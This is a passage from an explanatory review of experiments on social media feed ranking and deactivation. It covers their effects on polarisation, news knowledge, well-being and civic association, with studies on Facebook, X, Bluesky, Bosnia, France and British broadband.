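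engagement score = chance of a like + 2 × chance of a repost + 27 × chance of a reply

Suppose the candidate posts for Dana's feed include one mocking Republican voters, a Democratic senator's explanation of a health bill, and a report that mayors from both parties have raised money for flood victims. The table gives invented probabilities for Dana, and the ratings from 1 to 5 that she and typical members of each party would give the posts if asked.

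| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Engagement score | Dana's rating | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery of Republicans | 10% | 4% | 6% | 1.80 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Senator on health bill | 12% | 3% | 1% | 0.45 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Mayors' flood fund | 8% | 2% | 2% | 0.66 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Engagement ranking puts the mockery first, and 90% of its score comes from the chance that Dana will reply. That reply might well be a complaint, but the formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight. The senator's post comes last, although Dana is more likely to "like" it than either of the other posts.

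If the platform ranked posts by what Dana says she wants to see, the senator would come first and the mockery last. *Bridging-based ranking* orders posts by how well opposing groups receive them. One experimental feed in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version, scoring each post by the lower of the two parties' ratings. That rule puts the flood fund first with a 4 and gives the senator a 2 and the mockery a 1.

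In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and with a ranking based on users' stated preferences. Twitter's ranking showed users more angry posts and more attacks on the other party than the chronological feed did, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the anger and the attacks, but may also have strengthened echo chambers by favouring posts from users' own side.

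Engagement ranking had a similar effect on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, who randomly assigned 2,000 American users to different feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. An engagement feed that imitated the ranking on X and Facebook contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed, and nearly 80% more after the election. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how strongly others disapproved of toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

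### The 2020 experiments with Meta

The largest experiments on feed ranking needed the platform's cooperation, as the voting experiments had. Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta agreed to work with Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team and chose its 15 other researchers. The academics and Meta's staff designed the studies together, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plans, which they registered in advance, and on the text of the articles. Meta paid for the research, and its staff wrote the code that prepared the platform's data, which the academics checked.

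Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the academics less independent (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from late September to late December. These users spent much less time on the two platforms, and some spent more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, but posts from opposing sources also fell slightly. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge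 or turnout.

The chronological feed also contained more political content than Facebook's usual one, the opposite of what Brady found on Bluesky. Engagement ranking therefore does not have the same effect on every platform. Platforms choose different weights and add their own rules. For example, Facebook demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* gives this as the reason the chronological feed contained more misinformation.

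A second experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023) reported that this greatly reduced the political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but did not change polarisation or other political attitudes. The group without reshares seemed to know less about recent news, although the difference was unclear once the researchers weighted the results to represent all users. Reshares spread both accurate and false news, so removing them may leave people less informed.

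In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout, campaign donations or opinions of the candidates. The advertisements may have done little to persuade people, since most of those for the presidential candidates targeted existing supporters and the most common kind asked for money.

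Together with the experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources, these results are good evidence that such changes do little to political attitudes within a few months, but they do not rule out slower effects. The participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, so participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through Facebook's ranking and shared. If Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, people might write and share different things, which the experiments could not measure.

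### Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook's usual ranking also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, so readers could conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protected people from misinformation, when some of that protection came from the temporary changes.

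Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using a separate set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during the emergency period. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the share in the chronological feed is 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59.1, and undoing a 24% fall gives:

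59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

The ranked feed would then have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This correction is probably too large, because the fall began around election day, nearly halfway through the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Facebook's normal ranking may therefore still have reduced misinformation, but by less than the original article suggested.

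Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Their comparison is still a fair test of the feed Facebook used at the time. The criticism also matters less for the results on attitudes, because people with the chronological feed saw over two-thirds more untrustworthy content than those with the ranked feed and still did not become measurably more polarised.

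More generally, Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its ranking while it knows researchers are watching and change it back afterwards. They cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company dropped the emergency measures because it wanted to grow. Even without such a motive, results about a feed quickly become out of date. González-Bailón and Lazer note that since 2020 Facebook has added posts that its algorithm selects regardless of whom users follow. News also became less visible on Facebook between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

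### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments only tested turning engagement ranking off, in people who had already used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested turning it on as well as off. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's cooperation.

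The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. Some people in each group were assigned to the other feed, and the researchers compared them with those who kept the feed they already had.

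People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21.

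Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

These are intention-to-treat effects, and about 85% of participants said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed. Opinions seemed to change mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

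The researchers collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from several hundred participants to see what the algorithm changed. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, and their share hardly differed. The feeds differed more in their sources. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%.

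Gauthier and colleagues think the ranked feed had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase in following political activists came entirely from conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not remove them.

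This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effects when they removed ranking from Facebook users' feeds. If the explanation is right, trials in which people leave a platform should have larger effects, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow.

The experiment did not test this explanation directly, because no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The people who gained the ranked feed had previously chosen the chronological one, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in serious news than the people who lost it. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. A stronger test would give the ranked feed to a random group of chronological users for two months, then take it away and check whether their opinions went back.

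Elon Musk, X's owner, may not have intended the shift to the right. The experiment took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm simply promoted whatever held people's attention, which was more often conservative content at that time and place. The same method might push opinions the other way in another country, but people would still see more posts from political activists they never chose to follow.

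### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced insults but increased political posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how often people saw one kind of post. They recruited 1,256 American X users, all Democrats or Republicans, during the 2024 election campaign.

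Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with opponents. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

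The study consisted of two ten-day experiments, each with its own control group. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, so that people saw 23% more.

The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

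The confidence intervals for both results only just exclude zero, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from 0.17 to 4.79. Oddly, adding 23% had as large an effect as removing 91%. The added posts may have been more striking than the ones people usually saw, or one of the estimates may be wrong by chance. But the results are consistent with each other, since warmth towards the other party rose in one experiment and fell in the other. About three-quarters of participants also said they had not noticed any change to their experience of X.

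A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain thought that this study contradicted the results from Facebook. The two results could both be right, because Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained enough politics. Politics or social issues made up 32% of the posts these people saw, compared with about 7% for the typical Facebook user in 2020. Removing hostile posts changes little for someone whose feed contains little politics.

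In the 2024 version of their article, Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than others, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that X could demote hostile posts without much harm to its business, though the researchers warned that a larger trial might detect a small loss.

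### Five rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether a better feed would still help after months of use, and on more than one platform. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied them to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of randomly assigned users, while a control group kept the usual rankings. The final sample had 9,386 people.

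Two of the methods only reordered posts and comments. The first moved up those that a program rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and the second also moved down those containing insults or moral outrage. The other three brought in new posts. One replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value, as in Dana's third ranking, and another replaced them with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The last added news from 95 credible sources with different political leanings.

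Across all five methods, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees. A broader index, which also covered how comfortable people were with having friends in each party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. They also trusted other people in general a little more. Their support for political violence, their empathy with opponents and their knowledge of the news did not measurably change.

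All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but only two were clearly different from zero. Adding news reduced the index by 0.044 s.d., and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042 s.d. The method closest to bridging-based ranking had no clear effect. This is a weak test because the method relied on a language model's predictions of what Democrats and Republicans would like, which the researchers had not systematically checked against real people's opinions.

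Re-ranking barely changed how long people spent on the platforms. They spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. So a platform's existing ranking does not always keep people on the site as long as possible. Users rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen content that was bad for the world. The decline came mainly from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Unfamiliar posts may have been unpleasant to read, or may have displaced posts that people valued.

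Adding news and demoting toxic posts thus reduced polarisation by about the same amount, but only adding news measurably worsened the experience. Brady's Bluesky experiment also found benefits from a feed that demoted toxic posts and reduced the influence of the most prolific and extreme users. According to Northwestern University, people with this feed saw less outrage than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. But Bluesky's users lean left, so they may have agreed with one another more than users of a larger network would.

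Stray and colleagues calculate that a 1.5-degree change would reverse about two and a half years of the rise in American polarisation, and Piccardi and colleagues put their own effect at about three years. These comparisons do not mean that four such changes would undo a decade. There is no sign yet that the benefit accumulates, since six months of re-ranking had no larger an effect than one week did in the earlier study, although the methods differed.

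Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across groups, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the results may not apply to people who would not keep such an extension for months.

The extensions also could not change what people saw on their phones, because they work only in web browsers, as Makin reported of the one Piccardi's team built. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues avoided this problem by building a phone app that resembled X and could hide posts by chosen accounts, as described in *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*. Hiding political leaders' posts for 28 days made people less likely to believe misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources. However, about half of the people they recruited dropped out, far more than they had expected.

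A platform that changed its ranking for everyone might reduce polarisation more than these experiments did. Politicians and journalists who wanted an audience would have a reason to write less hostile posts, and users would pass on fewer hostile posts. Stray and colleagues expect such spillovers to help. Spillovers could also do harm, for example if campaigners learned to word attacks so that the classifier missed them.

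### Simulating a whole network

Because outsiders cannot re-rank a whole platform, some researchers simulate one. For *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a small artificial network in which language models acted as users who could post, repost and follow one another. Even with a very simple feed, these users formed partisan echo chambers, a few accounts gained most of the attention, and the most partisan users had more influence than others.

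Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and bridging-based ranking. The improvements were modest, and some remedies eased one problem but worsened another. A chronological feed, for example, spread attention more evenly but increased the influence of extreme users. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that these problems start when people repost in anger and others follow the accounts they discover through those reposts, and that re-ranking alone cannot prevent this.

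This agrees with Gauthier's finding that followed accounts matter, but a simulation cannot establish how people behave. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of social media, so they may exaggerate how partisan ordinary Republicans and Democrats are. Simulated users also have no jobs, families or other sources of news. The experiment shows that echo chambers can form under these rules, but not that they form for the same reason on X.

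In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a simpler model, without language models, to real data on how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. They estimated separately what people saw and how they responded. In their simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed made audiences less separate in every month and modestly reduced retweets. Trials that change the feeds of scattered individuals would miss this effect, because it concerns how the audiences of different accounts overlap.

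The model does not measure affective polarisation. It also assumes that people retweet only accounts they also retweeted the month before, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which was probably how X's algorithm had its most lasting effect.

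## What happens when people leave social media

Everyone in the feed experiments stayed on the platform, and most kept following the same accounts. If those accounts matter as much as Gauthier and colleagues think, quitting should change political opinions more than re-ranking the feed does. Deactivation experiments, which pay people to leave, can test this and whether people spend the freed time with others.

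### How the trials work

The largest trial, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), took place before the presidential election as part of the same collaboration with Meta as the feed experiments. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. The researchers asked people who clicked whether they would leave the platform for one week in return for $25, and for six weeks in return for $150. This left 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave and normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.

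A random 27% got the six-week offer, and the rest got the one-week offer and served as the control group. If the control group had carried on as usual instead, they might have dropped out more often, or answered the surveys differently because they knew they were only there for comparison. Both groups were away for the first week, so the trial measures the effect of the other five. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI tools. The treatment group earned $80 for staying away, while controls got $5.71, one day's pay at the study's rate of $40 a week.

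Meta's records showed who had kept to the agreement. The control group used the platform on about 90% of days once their week was over, and the group with the larger offer on 15–20%. The researchers scored each person's compliance as:

compliance = 1 − (share of days used ÷ control group's average share)

Someone who looked at Facebook on 18% of days would have a compliance score of 1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 0.8. The offer raised average compliance by almost 0.9 on both platforms, so the effect of leaving completely is only slightly larger than the intention-to-treat effect.

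Researchers working without Facebook's help need other ways to check whether participants stay off the platform. For a one-week trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina, reported in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that looked up each participant's profile twice a day. More than 98% of those who deactivated stayed away. In the French study *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) offered people €80 to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. The polling company checked accounts and sent reminders, but didn't record how many people had come back. Halfway through, only a little over a third of those assigned to leave said they had not looked at their feed at all. Some may have thought the question was about their usual habits. If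 they understood it correctly, the French results understate the effects of leaving.

Few people agree to take part in trials of leaving social media. Fewer than two in every thousand Facebook users whom Meta invited in 2020 ended up in the study, and advertisements in Bosnia recruited about the same proportion. The American volunteers were more liberal and more active in civic life than other users. Statistical weighting can correct for those differences, but not for the absence of people who would never give up Facebook for $25 a week, and Facebook may affect those people most.

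### Where the time goes

In the first large American trial, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants said they spent less time online and more time socialising with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. When people in Bosnia were asked how they had used the extra time, their most common answer was that they had spent more time than usual with friends and family.

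People are poor judges of how they spend their time, so the 2020 trial also paid some participants to let software record their phone use. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook cut the time spent on its app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9 minutes, because about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it but did not measurably reduce their total phone use, as they moved to apps such as Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

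Nine minutes a day away from the phone could include only a little more time with other people. This only weakly supports the idea that social media cause atomisation by taking time away from friends, at least among American adults in autumn 2020, when the pandemic also limited how much people could meet. The effect might be larger if everyone quit together, because one person who quits can't make their friends put down their phones.

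The recordings also affect how we should interpret the trials' findings about politics. Researchers compare people who use Facebook with people who have mostly replaced it with other apps, some of which carry similar posts. A finding of no political effect could mean that social media have no political influence, or that one platform has much the same influence as another.

### Less news and a slightly better mood

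The table compares the main trials. Effects are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means the outcome was lower among people assigned to leave. "Unclear" means the estimate did not pass the researchers' test for statistical significance.

| Trial | People | Time away | News knowledge | Issue polarisation | Affective polarisation | Participation | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
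| US, 2018 (Facebook) | 2,897 | 4 weeks | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.06 (unclear) | No clear effect on turnout | Better; anxiety −0.10 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 (Facebook) | 353 | 1 week | −0.27 | Not reported | Regard for other ethnic groups −0.24 | Not reported | +0.18 (unclear); anxiety −0.37 |
| US, 2020 (Facebook) | 19,857 | 6 weeks | −0.10 | No clear effect | −0.03 (unclear) | −0.17, mostly online acts | +0.06 |
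| US, 2020 (Instagram) | 15,585 | 6 weeks | No clear effect on overall knowledge | No clear effect | −0.03 (unclear) | −0.09, mostly online acts | +0.04 (unclear) |
| France, 2022 (Facebook) | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | −0.07 (political news) | Not reported | No clear effect | Not reported | +0.05 |

In every Facebook trial in the table, people who left knew less about the news. In 2020 they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court, or that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. The effect was a little under a fifth of the gap in news knowledge between Americans with and without a college degree.

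The French trial suggests why this happens. Arceneaux and colleagues asked people to judge 12 headlines, half of them invented. Those who left Facebook were worse at recognising true political stories, but no worse at recognising true stories about sports or entertainment, and no more likely to believe the invented headlines. They also spent less time following political news. This looks like a new form of Prior's by-product learning, in which people who would never open a newspaper learn some politics because a friend posted it.

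Facebook may spread false beliefs as well as true ones. In the 2020 trial, people who left were less likely to believe that voters had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, or to believe two false stories about Joe Biden and his family. Their overall ability to tell true stories from misinformation improved by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Since they also knew less about real events, the combined index of political knowledge hardly changed.

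Arceneaux and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss of knowledge. They sent about half of the people leaving Facebook four messages, which covered addiction, privacy, checking facts and staying civil. Between the two rounds of the election, this group knew slightly more about political news than the control group. Five days after the second round, both this group and the people who had left without messages knew less than the control group.

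The fall in participation in 2020 is less worrying than its size suggests. Of the six activities Allcott and colleagues counted, the fall came mainly from posting about politics and signing petitions online, which are harder without an account. Turnout did not change, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

Leaving also made little difference to people's mood. In the 2020 trial, quitting Facebook improved mood enough to move a person in the middle of the range past about two others in a hundred. This effect was a little over a fifth as large as that of a typical psychological treatment, such as a course in mindfulness. Mainly people over 35 benefited from leaving Facebook. The gain from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in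 advance, so the result for young women needs another trial to confirm it.

*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) combined ten studies with 4,674 participants and found no significant change in good mood, bad mood or life satisfaction. This does not contradict the larger trial of leaving Facebook in 2020, because even a single trial with 4,674 participants would have a margin of error of about 0.06 standard deviations either way, as large as the effect found in 2020.

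Asking people to cut down seems to work even less well than paying them to quit. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults, some of whom were told to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but the great majority went over the limit, as the Association for Psychological Science also reported in *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026). The experiments mainly show that young adults find it hard to follow such advice.

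Paying people to leave may have a more lasting effect on their habits. Over the nearly two months after the 2020 payments ended, people who had left spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control group. The 2018 trial also found a large and persistent drop in use.

### Why 2018 and 2020 differ

In 2018, people who left Facebook moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the centre on policy. In 2020, the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Both trials, however, found a small reduction in affective polarisation that was not statistically significant.

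Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the 2018 and 2020 results. First, politics fills television, conversation and other apps during a presidential election, so leaving one platform removes a smaller share of the politics people hear about than it would during midterms. Second, the two surveys asked about different issues. The 2020 questions covered the most prominent disputes of that autumn, such as mask rules and policing, and people may have settled their opinions on those before the trial began. The difference could also be due to chance, because the 2018 trial was much smaller. Facebook's emergency changes in 2020 are a less likely reason, because the fall in views of untrustworthy news began around election day, when the deactivation period was ending.

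The measure may also have missed a change, because the gap between two sides stays the same if both move in the same direction. In 2020, leaving Facebook made strong Democrats more partisan on the issues and seemed to make strong Republicans less so, though the change among Republicans was not statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with both groups moving to the left, which would fit with the shift to the right that Gauthier and colleagues later found on X.

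Voting results provide a little more evidence of such a shift. Leaving Facebook reduced Donald Trump's support by an amount equal to 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden. The result just missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance to allow for the number of outcomes they tested. They were also cautious because people's opinion of Trump barely changed, and a change that small would normally go with less than a third of the estimated effect on votes. If the effect is real, Facebook helped Trump in 2020, while Twitter, according to Fujiwara and colleagues, hurt him.

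The 2020 result suggests that leaving social media slightly reduces affective polarisation. The estimated reduction of 0.031 standard deviations equals about one and a half years of the long-run rise in American affective polarisation, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about three years. Re-ranking feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced a similar index by 0.027 standard deviations. Quitting may therefore reduce polarisation about as much as a better feed, but people who quit lose the news that the feed would provide. Neither result supports the prediction that leaving should have much larger effects than re-ranking because it removes the accounts people follow.

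Like the feed experiments, the 2020 trial could not detect slow effects. Leaving had no measurable effect on whether people thought the election was fair, but the trial ended before the campaign to overturn the result was fully under way, so the researchers could not test the effect of what people saw on Facebook after the vote.

### When the alternative is a divided town

Leaving Facebook made people in Bosnia and Herzegovina rate other ethnic groups less warmly than a control group did, and they also seemed less willing to cooperate with those groups. Asimovic and colleagues ran the trial in July 2019, around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys in 1995. Arguments about the war fill social media that week, and the researchers had expected people who avoided them to feel friendlier towards other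 ethnic groups.

The researchers then compared participants by where they lived. Leaving Facebook had no effect on attitudes in ethnically mixed towns, but clearly worsened them in towns where nearly everyone belonged to the same group. People in those towns may meet members of other groups only online. Without Facebook, they spent the week of the commemoration with relatives and neighbours who shared their memories of the war. In *How do social media influence ethnic polarization* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics), Nejla Asimovic concluded that leaving social media is "not a panacea to ethnic polarization".

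This result needs caution because the comparison between towns was not part of the original plan and the sample was small. After learning their assignment, 92 of the 263 people asked to leave did not confirm in time that they would take part, compared with 64 of the 258 controls, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the trial in Cyprus in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* and found no clear effect on ethnic attitudes overall. The mix of people's offline contacts again seemed to matter, but only among those who took part in 2021. In France, leaving Facebook did not change how people felt about citizens of North African or other African origin.

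The Bosnian trial also removed more of people's social media than the American ones did. By one estimate, Facebook had 99% of the Bosnian social media market in 2019 and about half of the American one. The Bosnian trial excluded regular users of Twitter and Reddit, and its participants had few similar apps to move to. This could help explain why their news knowledge and anxiety fell so much, although small trials often overestimate effects.

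### The 23-country experiment

Arceneaux and colleagues pooled their results with those of the earlier trials. On average, leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, reduced political knowledge by 0.09, and had a close to zero effect on polarisation. But these trials were run in only a few countries, and the Bosnian trial suggests that an average can hide opposite effects in different places.

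*Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes the Global Social Media Experiment, a planned two-week trial of reduced social media use with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. The researchers will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups and well-being, and compare the effects across countries that differ in wealth, equality and level of democracy. They first tested the method on 894 people in three countries.

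*Nature* reviewed the plan and accepted the article in principle before the main data collection, which makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished. The team has also withheld its pilot results so that academics and the public can try to predict the outcome. The team planned to collect data throughout 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

With 8,000 participants, the experiment should be able to detect an average effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, but it will be much less informative about any one country. If participants were split evenly, each country would have about 350, as many as in the Bosnian trial, and a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Explaining differences between countries will be harder still, because rich countries also tend to be more democratic, and 23 countries are too few to separate the effects of wealth and democracy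 reliably.

The experiment could show whether people outside the United States and Europe also lose news knowledge when they use social media less. Such a loss may matter most where the government controls newspapers and television, since people there may have no other source of independent news. The experiment's four main outcomes do not include voting, protest or other civic participation. Participants will cut down on social media rather than quit. If they find this as hard as the young adults who tried to keep to a daily limit, the measured effect could be small even where social media matter a great deal.

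## Associations, friendships and loneliness

Friendships and clubs take years to build, so trials in which people leave a platform for a few weeks cannot test the claim of atomisation, which is about change over decades. The claim combines three changes that can happen separately: people may belong to fewer associations, have fewer or less close friends, or feel lonelier. For example, a man can let his union membership lapse without losing a friend, and a widow who lives alone may rarely feel lonely.

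*Scrolling Alone*, an American Affairs review of Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024), argues that smartphones have isolated people from one another and destroyed the shared public world that politics requires. It draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who studied Nazism and Stalinism and wrote that "isolated men are powerless by definition".

### Putnam and the years before the internet

Between 1980 and 1993, the number of Americans who went bowling rose by about 10%, but the number who bowled in leagues fell by about 40%. Robert Putnam named *Bowling Alone* after this contrast, and found that Americans were also leaving parent-teacher associations, unions and civic clubs. He thought this mattered for democracy because league members talk about schools and taxes between turns, often with people they would not have chosen as friends.

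The decline began in the 1960s, so the internet cannot have started it. Putnam attributed roughly half of it to the passing of a generation that had grown up with the Depression and the Second World War, and perhaps a quarter to television. He blamed long commutes and lack of time for much of the rest. He was unsure whether the internet would help reverse the decline or make it worse.

Putnam also distinguished *bonding* ties, between people who are already close, such as relatives and old friends, from *bridging* ties, between people from different backgrounds. People often form bridging ties in associations. A country could lose many of its bridging ties while its people remained as close to their friends as ever.

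Researchers have two theories about how the internet affects such ties. *Social infrastructure and digitalisation as drivers of (dis)connection*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls them displacement and stimulation. According to displacement theory, time online reduces time with other people, and weak online contacts replace strong ones. According to stimulation theory, online contact supplements meeting in person, because it helps friends arrange to meet and keep in touch in between.

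As with turnout, the internet's effect depends on what people give up to go online. Suppose Tom starts to spend two hours online every evening. His friends lose nothing if he used to watch television alone, but his party's local branch loses an active member if he used to spend Tuesday evenings there. By the time the internet arrived, television had already replaced many of the social evenings that Putnam wanted to revive, which limited how much further harm the internet could do.

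### Broadband and British associations

Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, tested for displacement in Britain using annual surveys of the same people. As in several of the turnout studies, they relied on how far people lived from their telephone exchange, because the first two kilometres of copper wire cut broadband speed by about half.

Fewer than a fifth of British households had broadband in 2004, and nearly 80% had it by 2010. Geraci and colleagues used data on nearly 20,000 people, running to 2017, to compare each person's memberships before and after 2005. They checked whether memberships changed differently for people living near a telephone exchange than for people living farther away, and allowed for a separate trend in each neighbourhood.

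After 2005, people near an exchange became less likely to belong to an association or take part in its activities. Each kilometre closer reduced the probability by 0.71 percentage points. Distances had a standard deviation of 1.84 kilometres, so the typical difference was:

0.71 × 1.84 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

This is a fall of nearly 5%, since about 28% of people took part in an association. The margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 2 percentage points. Geraci and colleagues calculate that the fall amounts to about 450,000 fewer people taking part nationwide. Before 2005, distance from the exchange did not predict changes in membership.

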